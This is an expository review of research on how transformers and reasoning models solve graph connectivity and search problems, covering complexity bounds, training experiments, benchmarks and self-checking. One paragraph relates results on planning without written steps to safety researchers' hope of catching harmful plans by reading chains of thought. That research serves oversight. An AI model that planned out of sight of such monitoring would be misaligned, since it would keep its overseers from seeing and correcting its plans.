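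$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{NL} \subseteq \mathsf{P}$$

P contains the problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. L contains the problems that a machine can solve with very little memory, about enough for a few pointers into the input. NL is the same for machines that can guess, which succeed if some series of guesses leads to the answer. Such a machine can solve directed connectivity by repeatedly guessing the next node while remembering only the current one. Undirected connectivity is one of the hardest problems in L, and directed connectivity is one of the hardest in NL. If TC⁰ ≠ NL, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer directed connectivity questions directly on graphs of every size. The same holds for undirected connectivity if TC⁰ ≠ L. Most theorists believe both assumptions, but they are unproven.

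In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal added written steps. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens after an input of $n$ tokens. They proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

where TIME and SPACE limit the steps and the memory of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

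The proof of the left-hand side has the transformer write one token per machine step, recording what changed on the tape. To read a position on the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the most recent token that changed it. The right-hand side holds because the written text is the only memory that lasts from one token to the next, apart from a small amount of working space. The consequences for connectivity depend on the length of the chain:

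| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Directed connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems in L | No, if L ≠ NL |
| About $n$ | At least everything a Turing machine can do in $n$ steps | Unsettled |
| About $n^2$ | At least everything a Turing machine can do in $n^2$ steps | Yes |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P | Yes |

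The $n^2$ comes from depth-first search, which takes about $n$ steps on a computer that can jump to any place in memory. A Turing machine has to move along its tape one position at a time, which can raise the number of steps to $n^2$. For an edge list of 400 tokens, that is 160,000 steps, far more than a sensible search would take. Merrill and Sabharwal think fewer may be enough.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can give the answers directly for inputs of every length. (NC¹ is the class for circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.) But a transformer can write out a correct solution with only five layers for arithmetic and four for equations.

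Their other main result covers dynamic programming, in which each value depends on a few earlier ones. It applies only if the positions of those earlier values don't depend on the content of the input. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm seems to meet this condition if the graph is written as a matrix, because each new distance depends on three earlier distances in known places. Breadth-first search on a shuffled edge list doesn't, because the edges determine what to look up next.

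*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a benefit from written steps without relying on unproven assumptions. The task is to apply a series of functions one after another, which is much like following edges in a graph where every node has one outgoing edge. A one-layer transformer that writes out its steps can do this with few parameters, while a transformer with as many layers as there are functions needs far more to answer directly.

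These limits apply only to large enough inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve small cases of a problem that it can't solve in general. NLGraph's connectivity problems are small and shallow, so these limits are no reason to expect direct answers to fail on them.

### Writing a path and writing a search

Feng and colleagues set aside the question of how a prompt gets a model to write a useful chain. For graphs, this is a serious gap, because several very different texts could count as a step-by-step answer to the A-to-G question:

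| Output | What the model writes | When it must settle B or E |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | A, E, F, G | Right after A, with nothing else written |
| Forward path | A leads to E; E leads to F; F leads to G | Right after "A leads to", with nothing else written |
| Breadth-first search | A leads to B and E; B leads to C; E leads to F; C leads to D; F leads to G | After it has found G |
| Backward trace | G comes from F; F comes from E; E comes from A | Never, because each node has one incoming edge |

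Writing out the forward path makes the only hard decision no easier than it is in a direct answer, although the path looks like reasoning. To choose E, the model must still work out within a single token that G is three edges away in that direction. In the search and the backward trace, each clause requires roughly one lookup, and the model can read the earlier results from its own text.

The backward trace is this easy only because no node except F has an edge to G. If a node X that can't be reached from A also had an edge to G, the model would have to choose between F and X. Tracing back would then be an ordinary search that starts from G.

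The printed samples from NLGraph contain routes, with no queue or set of visited nodes to record a search. GPT-3.5's wrong answer on connectivity was a single finished route, while the shortest-path answers compare whole routes before choosing one. Models tend to imitate the examples in a CoT prompt, so NLGraph's examples probably have the same form. If so, its CoT scores measure the effect of writing routes, and the theorems about written search don't apply to them.

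### Why models trained on paths guess the first step

Ordinary training on finished paths can produce the same problem. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained models on graphs made of several equally long arms leading out from one centre. The model had to write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. The seven-node graph has this shape, with A at the centre and two arms of three edges. Each training set had 200,000 graphs with shuffled edges and random node numbers, and the test graphs had the same shape.

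The models included a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All fitted the training data, but on new graphs they found the right path about as often as random guessing, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five.

During training, a model predicts each token of the correct answer given all the correct tokens before it. If the answer is A, E, F, G, the model can predict F just by looking up the edge leaving E, and G by looking up the edge leaving F. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. When they gave the models a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm of the graph to its end, whether or not it contained the goal.

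Because of the shortcut, the first node is the only token that could train the model to plan, and it provides a poor training signal. To predict it, the model has to combine several lookups correctly, and getting most of them right doesn't reduce the error at all. With ten candidate operations at each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations works.

Bachmann and Nagarajan then trained the models to write the same paths from the goal back to the centre. Accuracy rose sharply, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. The information and the network were the same, so the improvement came from the order of writing.

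They also tried hiding the correct earlier tokens during training, which makes the shortcut impossible. The models then learned to plan on some easier graphs, but in most cases they couldn't fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examines the failure, also notes that this method did not work consistently. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the proposed cause than the reversed paths are.

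### How far models plan without written steps

Later work found that the failure isn't total. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used the same kind of graph but asked only for the first node on the path. The researchers trained each model on arms of a single length, so it couldn't learn short searches first and then extend them. The table shows the longest arms on which each model did better than guessing.

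| Model | Training or prompt | Steps planned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Question alone | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Few-shot | 7 |

These figures are generous because a model counted as planning at a given length if it detectably beat chance for at least one of the five numbers of arms tested. They are the greatest lengths at which the models showed any ability. Still, the three-step result means that a very small transformer can learn to answer questions like the A-to-G one directly.

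Eight layers could in principle follow far more than three edges, so the network's size can't be the main limit. Adding layers to the small transformer did not help. GPT-4o never did better than guessing when the researchers trained it directly on arms of six or more edges, but after training on shorter arms, it could handle arms of up to eight edges. Xu and colleagues conclude that the hard part is discovering the strategy from final answers alone.

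Xu and colleagues removed the obstacle by training models to write the backward trace. The models solved arms of 20 edges, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. The researchers then phased out the written trace so that the small transformer learned to work without it. With two arms, it reached perfect accuracy on lengths up to six, twice the length it had learned to solve by itself.

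Xu and colleagues ran these tests because some safety researchers hope to catch harmful plans by reading models' chains of thought, which works only if models can't make such plans without writing them down. The results also suggest that these models can look ahead one or two steps in a single pass, which is as far as most random-graph problems in benchmarks require. Dense graphs may be harder to search than the sparse ones tested, where each node beyond the centre has a single outgoing edge.

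### When models write out the search

Transformers learn to plan much further ahead when trained on a mix of depths. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes a six-layer transformer that represents each token internally with only 16 numbers. The researchers trained it on 883 million problems spread evenly over the range of lookaheads, with graphs of up to 41 nodes. It chose the right next node almost perfectly, even at a lookahead of 20. Another model, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger.

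To find out how such models searched, the researchers changed individual attention weights and input tokens and recorded which changes altered the result. The models had learned to track the set of nodes reachable from each node, for all nodes at once, and to merge these sets in each layer, which can double the search distance every time. They often merged smaller sets than they could have, probably because they had more layers than they needed.

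But as the graphs grew, the share of training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. For each graph size, the researchers trained an eight-layer model from 14 random starting points, using 236 million examples per run. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, making the model larger did not reduce the training needed to learn the task.

Next, the researchers let the model write out its search in one of two ways. In the depth-first version, the model received the graph and the nodes visited so far and had to give the next node. The other version split each step into two questions, asking which visited node still had an unvisited neighbour and what that neighbour was. Models with three and four layers could now learn the task on graphs of any size, as the theory predicts. They still had more trouble learning it on larger graphs, and larger models still needed no less total computation than smaller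 ones.

Depth-first search is probably harder than the easy backward traces in *The Depth Ceiling* because the model must do more work between written steps. Each step of a backward trace takes one lookup. When a depth-first search reaches a dead end, it must return to an earlier node with an unvisited neighbour. The list of visited nodes doesn't show which nodes have one, so the model has to check the edges of several nodes before it writes the next token.

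The researchers expect that standard training won't produce transformers that search reliably, whatever their size. Their experiments are weak evidence for such a broad prediction, because the models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and were trained only on this task. They acknowledge that much larger models or other training methods might succeed.

### One long chain or many short ones

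If a model has to guess at the hard choice in one chain, generating several chains with different guesses might compensate. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on connectivity. Each problem contains two separate copies of a graph, with a start node in one copy and a possible end node in each. The model must say which end node is connected to the start, so guessing scores 50%.

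If L is not contained in TC⁰, the accuracy of a majority vote over chains of a fixed length provably stays close to 50% on some large graphs, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the graph's size. This is because a majority vote is a threshold gate, and adding one to a TC⁰ circuit gives another TC⁰ circuit. But a single chain whose length grows with the graph can solve the problem.

In a simplified model of a written search, each step reveals the neighbours of one node. If the graph consists of two separate lines of $L$ nodes each, $L-1$ steps always give the right answer, while $(L-2)/2$ steps or fewer do no better than a coin flip. For lines of ten nodes, nine steps are enough, but four are no better than guessing, however many four-step chains are run.

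Their main experiments use "bridge" graphs, a series of junctions. From each junction, a short route and a long route lead to the next one, and a third route is a dead end. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on three kinds of chain with the same total amount of training text. This is how often each model wrote a valid route or search on graphs of depth five:

| Chains in the training data | Valid chains |
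|---|---|
| Shortest path from start to end | 0.0% |
| A path without its detours | 11.16% |
| Every node in the order a depth-first search visits it | 100% |

The path-trained models behaved as if they chose a random exit at each junction. There are three exits at the first junction and four at each later one, because one of the routes back is also unexplored. The chance of always taking the shortest route through $d$ junctions is therefore

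$$\frac{1}{3 \times 4^{\,d-1}}$$

which is 1 in 768 for $d = 5$. The shortest-path chains are perfect solutions, yet they were the worst training data, since they contain no example of what to do after a wrong turn.

The written search also has to include enough of the steps. Transformers with only two layers failed on the deeper graphs when the training chains listed each node once, but solved the task consistently when the chains also included the steps back from dead ends.

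Sampling many chains can do the same job as one depth-first chain, but it takes much more computation. At 1 success in 768, it takes about 1,800 chains to reach 95% accuracy, if a checker can recognise a valid path and the model guesses when no chain finds one. Without a checker, a majority vote would need about 1.6 million chains, assuming that the failed chains guess at random.

Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern in three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, on a 34-node graph. They cut the chains off at different lengths and made the models answer. The models needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Voting over up to 64 chains helped only once the chains were long enough to do better than guessing. Beyond a certain length, adding chains was a better use of tokens than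 lengthening them.

This explains some of the disappointing results from self-consistency voting, which improves accuracy only when the individual chains do better than guessing. On the A-to-G question, if every chain writes a forward path and picks B or E at random, each is right half the time, and so is a majority vote over any odd number of them.

A shortage of written steps doesn't explain the connectivity scores in NLGraph, where CoT was right 84.6% of the time. If the errors of five sampled chains were independent, a majority vote would raise that to about 97%, but the actual vote stayed within three points of the single-chain score. The chains must have made the same mistakes on the same questions, as they would if the model leaned towards one answer or relied on a shortcut. Longer chains wouldn't necessarily fix either problem.

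Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried to improve the model trained on paths without showing it any searches. They sampled its answers to 500,000 problems, trained it on the chains that formed valid evidence, and repeated this. On graphs of depth three, the share of valid chains rose from 21.16% to 92.02% after four rounds. The chains grew longer each time. Some of the first valid chains took a wrong route and turned back, which the original training data never showed, and training on them made the model backtrack more often.

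## Models trained to reason step by step

In Mirtaheri and colleagues' last experiment, a small transformer learned to backtrack from dead ends by training on its own successful chains. Reasoning models are trained in a similar way on a much larger scale. Their developers reward correct final answers regardless of the chain, so training strengthens long searches, backtracking and self-checks when they lead to correct answers. A CoT prompt only shows a few finished solutions, which on graph problems often give just the route and not the search that found it.

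The gains from CoT prompts may therefore be small because written chains are a poor way to solve graph problems, or because models released before 2025 rarely wrote the kind of chain that solves them.

### The same model with and without the training

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, an ordinary chat model, so the two make a fairly clean comparison. Rameshkumar and colleagues ran both models and two OpenAI models on NLGraph's hard connectivity problems, and compared the results with the original ones from 2023.

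| Model | Required answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, few-shot | yes or no | 77 |
| text-davinci-003, CoT | yes or no | 77 |
| text-davinci-003, CoT with voting | yes or no | 83 |
| GPT-4o | full path | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | full path | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | full path | 96 |
| o3-mini | full path | 99 |

Adding steps to the prompt did not improve text-davinci-003's performance, while training to reason cut the DeepSeek model's error rate from 21% to 4%. The newer models also had to write out a valid path, but their task was easier in one respect. The goal was always reachable in this evaluation, so they never had to establish that no path exists. When no path existed in Dai and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 was wrong about two-thirds of the time.

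GrAlgoBench provides a second comparison on harder problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B can answer with its long reasoning switched on or off, using the same weights. It can still write ordinary steps with the switch off, so this compares untrained and trained chains of thought. The table shows majority-vote accuracy on the three tasks, including diameter, that Zhang and colleagues class as exploration.

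| Nodes | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–80 | 16 | 51 | | |
| 81–120 | 7 | 21 | 34 | 69 |
| 121–160 | 7 | 9 | 22 | 50 |

Long reasoning tripled Qwen3-32B's score on the two smaller graph sizes, and R1 scored at least twice as high as V3. (R1's voted score always equals its score for getting at least one answer right, so it may have answered each question only once.) These gains are far larger than those from CoT prompts on similar tasks in GraphOmni, where scores changed by less than six points. So the limited benefit is mostly specific to prompted chains. But at 121 to 160 nodes, Qwen3-32B's advantage had vanished and R1's score had fallen to 50%.

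### The Deep Reasoning Dataset

Lookahead is the number of search rounds needed to determine the first step. NLGraph's hard problems have an average lookahead of at most about 1.8, so near-perfect scores on them are weak evidence about deeper searches. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, which has 2,220 problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800. The start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, and there are ten graphs for each combination of lookahead and branch count. The prompt lists the directed edges as pairs of numbers, and the model has to give the whole path.

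Accuracy collapsed in every model Rameshkumar and colleagues tested. R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate at longer lookaheads than V3 and GPT-4o, but their accuracy also dropped abruptly at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner when the start had more branches. The researchers could afford to run OpenAI's larger o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none of the others.

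The dataset also contains chains with lengths from 2 to 1,536, which require no search. The models did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches but still failed on long chains. When the prompt listed a chain's edges in the order of travel, though, all the models scored close to 100%.

That last result is the most informative one in the study. These models can follow a long path if the next edge is always the next item in the list, but they fail when they have to find the right edge in a shuffled list hundreds of times in a row. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by their reasoning ability. The limit could just as well be in looking up edges, the part of a search that written steps help with least.

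Their inspection of R1's chains supports the same conclusion. They read 20 chains in which R1 wrongly answered that no path exists and 20 in which it gave a wrong path, all on problems with a lookahead of at least 300. One chain can contain several mistakes.

| Mistake | "No path" answers | Wrong paths |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an edge partway along | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Missed an edge leaving the start | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
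| Invented an edge | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In one chain, R1 wrote down the edge it needed, from node 860 to node 227, and then wrote that the list did not contain it. After such a slip, the rest of the search was usually consistent, but it continued in the wrong branch. If R1 stopped there, it answered "no path". To give a path anyway, it had to invent an edge, and 11 of the 20 wrong paths combined a missed edge with an invented one.

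A small, constant error rate would produce a similar collapse. At 99% accuracy per edge, a model would find 72% of 32-edge paths, 28% of 128-edge paths and 0.6% of 512-edge paths. An abrupt fall therefore doesn't show that the models lack a search procedure, only that they can't run one for long without a mistake.

Token limits, a disputed point in *The Illusion of Thinking*, explain little here because R1 and o3-mini rarely reached them. Their chains also got shorter as the lookahead grew, whereas a thorough search should get longer. The shorter chains are consistent with the missed edges, since a search that misses an edge early ends early.

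Rameshkumar and colleagues also rewrote the same graphs as logic puzzles made of invented words. An edge became a rule such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf", and the model had to name only the next step of a proof. Reasoning models' accuracy fell to about the level of guessing at a lookahead of about 16 to 32, far smaller than when the graphs were written as lists of numbers. The longer text for each edge probably makes each edge harder to look up.

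To judge how much this matters in practice, the researchers measured lookahead between pairs of nodes in real networks, including a large knowledge graph drawn from Wikidata. In that graph, 99% of pairs have a lookahead of 100 or less, which is within the range that reasoning models handled. This comparison overstates what the models can do, because a network of that size would never fit in a prompt and a longer list of edges makes every lookup harder.

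### The same graph with longer names

In GrAlgoBench, larger graphs take more work to solve and more text to describe. Most models' accuracy fell below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes, and either factor could explain the drop. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues kept the graphs the same and lengthened only the node names. They wrote out 50 graphs, each with 80 nodes and 200 edges, at five lengths from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The correct algorithm and the number of steps it needed were the same at every length.

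On the heaviest-triangle task (finding three mutually joined nodes with the largest total weight), DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 100% at 4,000 tokens to 22% at 64,000, and gpt-oss-120B's fell from 68% to 10%. This scoring is generous because it counts a problem as solved if any of the model's answers was right.

The longest prompts are unusual, though, because each node name is as long as a paragraph. They use 64,000 tokens for 200 edges, or 400 node mentions, plus a weight for each of the 80 nodes, so each mention takes more than 100 tokens. A model that copies such names writes a very long chain, and one that abbreviates them has to keep track of the abbreviations. The experiment is good evidence that the text alone can make a reasoning model fail on a graph it could otherwise solve. It is weaker evidence about ordinary long graphs, which have short names and many edges.

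### Checking their own answers

A model that writes out its reasoning can also check its work, and for graph problems checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to give every node one of a few colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Finding a colouring with three colours is NP-hard, but checking one takes a single pass over the edges.

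Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested how well GPT-4 colours graphs and checks colourings, using 100 graphs with 10 to 17 nodes and about 24 edges each. GPT-4 coloured 16 correctly at the first attempt. After it had criticised and revised its answers for up to 15 rounds, one final colouring was correct. It had produced a correct colouring for 40 of the graphs along the way but never identified it as correct. Given 100 correct colourings to check, it accepted two.

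Misreading the edges can't explain this. In tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4 made at most about one error per 160 edges when copying graphs, so it should read 24 edges without a mistake at least 86% of the time. Instead, GPT-4 typically picked two nodes with the same colour and claimed an edge between them that did not exist.

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 checked 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of the correct colourings in a set of the same size and make-up. Its overall accuracy as a checker was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring. The table compares several ways of using GPT-4 on the 100 graphs and on 100 Blocksworld problems.

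| Method | Graph colouring | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 16 | 40 |
| GPT-4 checks and retries | 2 | 55 |
| A program checks and only replies "wrong" | 38 | 60 |
| 15 separate attempts, a program picks any correct one | 40 | 68 |
| 15 separate attempts, majority vote | 14 | 42 |

Self-checking helped on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 wrongly rejected only about 15% of correct plans. On graph colouring, GPT-4 could often generate a correct answer but almost never recognise that it was correct, and telling it only that an answer was wrong worked as well as giving it a full list of errors.

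Reasoning models should do better, because training gives no reward to a chain whose checks lead it to abandon a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues examined these models' self-checks on GrAlgoBench. They split each chain at words such as "wait" and "but", which often open a check or a change of approach, and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, label each piece. In most cases, fewer than 30% of the self-checks correctly identified an earlier error. Zhang and colleagues call the rest ineffective and blame them for much of the chains' excess length.

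That measure underrates a good checker. If only two of ten checks have an error to find, a perfect checker is "effective" 20% of the time. The share of all errors that the checks caught would be more useful, but it can't be worked out from the 30%. In chains that reached the correct answer, on average at least 88% of the text came before that answer first appeared, which leaves little room for the endless revising that ruined GPT-4's colourings. But R1's failures on the Deep Reasoning Dataset show that checks also miss errors, since one dropped edge was enough to settle the answer.

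### Long plans without a search

The best contrary evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, in which Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems. The goal was to move a few blocks, buried in separate towers, into one new tower. The prompt listed, in shuffled order, which block sat on which, so the model had to reconstruct each tower, much as it would have to trace a path through a graph from a shuffled list of edges.

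The shortest plan has a simple length. If $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of goal block $b$, and there are $k$ goal blocks, it is

$$C = 2\sum_b d(b) + 2(k-1)$$

because moving each obstacle to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block after the first. In the smallest problem of one series, with 50 blocks, block 3 has to go on top of block 16. Seven blocks cover one and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has $2 \times 10 + 2 = 22$ actions.

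Gemini solved problems with more than 100 goal blocks. By the formula, a plan of that size has roughly 750 actions, so a model would need about 99.9% accuracy per action to solve half of such problems. Gemini's reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan, at about 47 tokens per action, which Bohnet and colleagues take as evidence that it simulated the plan step by step.

They also disguised the problems as abstract graph-rewriting exercises that didn't mention blocks or towers. Gemini still solved large ones, so it had not merely memorised how people describe Blocksworld. Its failures began at around 90 goal blocks and became constant after 150.

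Two conventional planning programs did worse than Gemini. LAMA, which accepts longer plans to save time, ran into trouble at about 25 goal blocks. A version of A\*, a search that guarantees the shortest plan, solved nothing within its 60-second limit. Both are general programs that search over all possible arrangements, which these problems don't require because each goal block has its own tower and the towers can be cleared one after another. A few lines of code for this layout would solve any of them instantly. Gemini noticed the structure and then carried out a long procedure accurately.

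Gemini's plans were also further from optimal than the paper's summary suggests. Bohnet and colleagues describe it as tracking the optimal length almost exactly, but on the series with growing numbers of goal blocks it solved about 58% of problems and found the shortest plan for only 21%. Most of its valid plans were therefore longer than necessary, though perhaps only slightly. When each tower held two goal blocks, so that clearing one could affect the other, it still solved about 58% of problems, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were 25 to 35% too long.

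The study conflicts less with the Deep Reasoning Dataset than it seems to. Only one block can sit directly on another, so tracing a tower upwards never involves a choice, much like the backward traces that small transformers learned quickly. But a problem with 100 goal blocks still requires several hundred lookups in a list of about 650 blocks. That is beyond the depth at which the accuracy of R1 and o3-mini collapsed, so Gemini 3 Pro probably makes fewer lookup errors than those two models.

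### Training on graph problems

If reasoning models improved because of their training, graph problems might make good training material, since programs can generate and grade any number of them. Early attempts, such as GraphWiz, trained models on worked solutions, but the models transferred poorly to new tasks. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reviews the later work and reports that reinforcement learning has consistently done better.

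The main example is *G1* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train models on a varied set of artificial graph tasks. After 300 training steps, the models had improved significantly at several levels of difficulty. They also improved on graph tasks outside their training, real-world graph tasks and general reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had found much less transfer with NLGift, where training on one graph task helped with another in only 8 of 24 cases. But they trained older models on a few hundred solutions to a single task, so the difference could come from *G1*'s variety of tasks as well as its reinforcement learning.

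*NPG-Muse* (2025) trains models on NP-hard graph problems because the work of solving them grows so fast with graph size that even a small graph calls for a long chain of reasoning, while an exact program can still compute the right answer for grading. The researchers trained models first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, which was meant to make the chains more efficient. Training covered only small graphs, but accuracy rose markedly on large ones. Models trained to follow fixed examples had tended to fail when moving from small graphs to large ones.

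Besides reinforcement learning, ordinary next-token training also works. In *Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued this training for three small models on 10.9 billion tokens of graph problems. To avoid teaching bad procedures, they had an expert write a program for each task, recorded the program's intermediate results, and had GPT-4o turn these into prose. The data also included code and step-by-step records of programs running. The resulting models, called GraphMind, gained up to 4.9% in mathematics and up to 21.2% on other reasoning tasks. These gains came from training on steps that a correct algorithm had taken, and a CoT prompt with a handful of examples can't provide such training.

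### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The models in the Deep Reasoning Dataset study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its collapse points are already history. GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI introduced, offers a more recent series. The model has to carry out a breadth-first search on a graph that takes up a long prompt. AI Stats lists these scores for prompts under 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Date | Accuracy |
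|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 94 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 14 February 2026 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 93 |

In eight months, the gap between OpenAI's models and a perfect score shrank from more than 20 percentage points to about 6. Longer prompts were still much harder in the spring of 2026. In May, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, which covers prompts over 128,000 tokens, listed leading scores of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the newer of the two Claude models, is dated 7 April.

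By September 2026, the leading laboratories had moved on to other tests of long prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has no GraphWalks score. Its long-context section covers only ProgramBench, in which the model rebuilds a program from its compiled form. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead gives results for a retrieval test in which the model must find one of eight similar items in a long text. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

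Better retrieval should prevent many of the missed edges that ended R1's searches. It is hard to judge how many from a test that asks for one item at a time, because following a path of 300 edges takes 300 correct lookups in a row.
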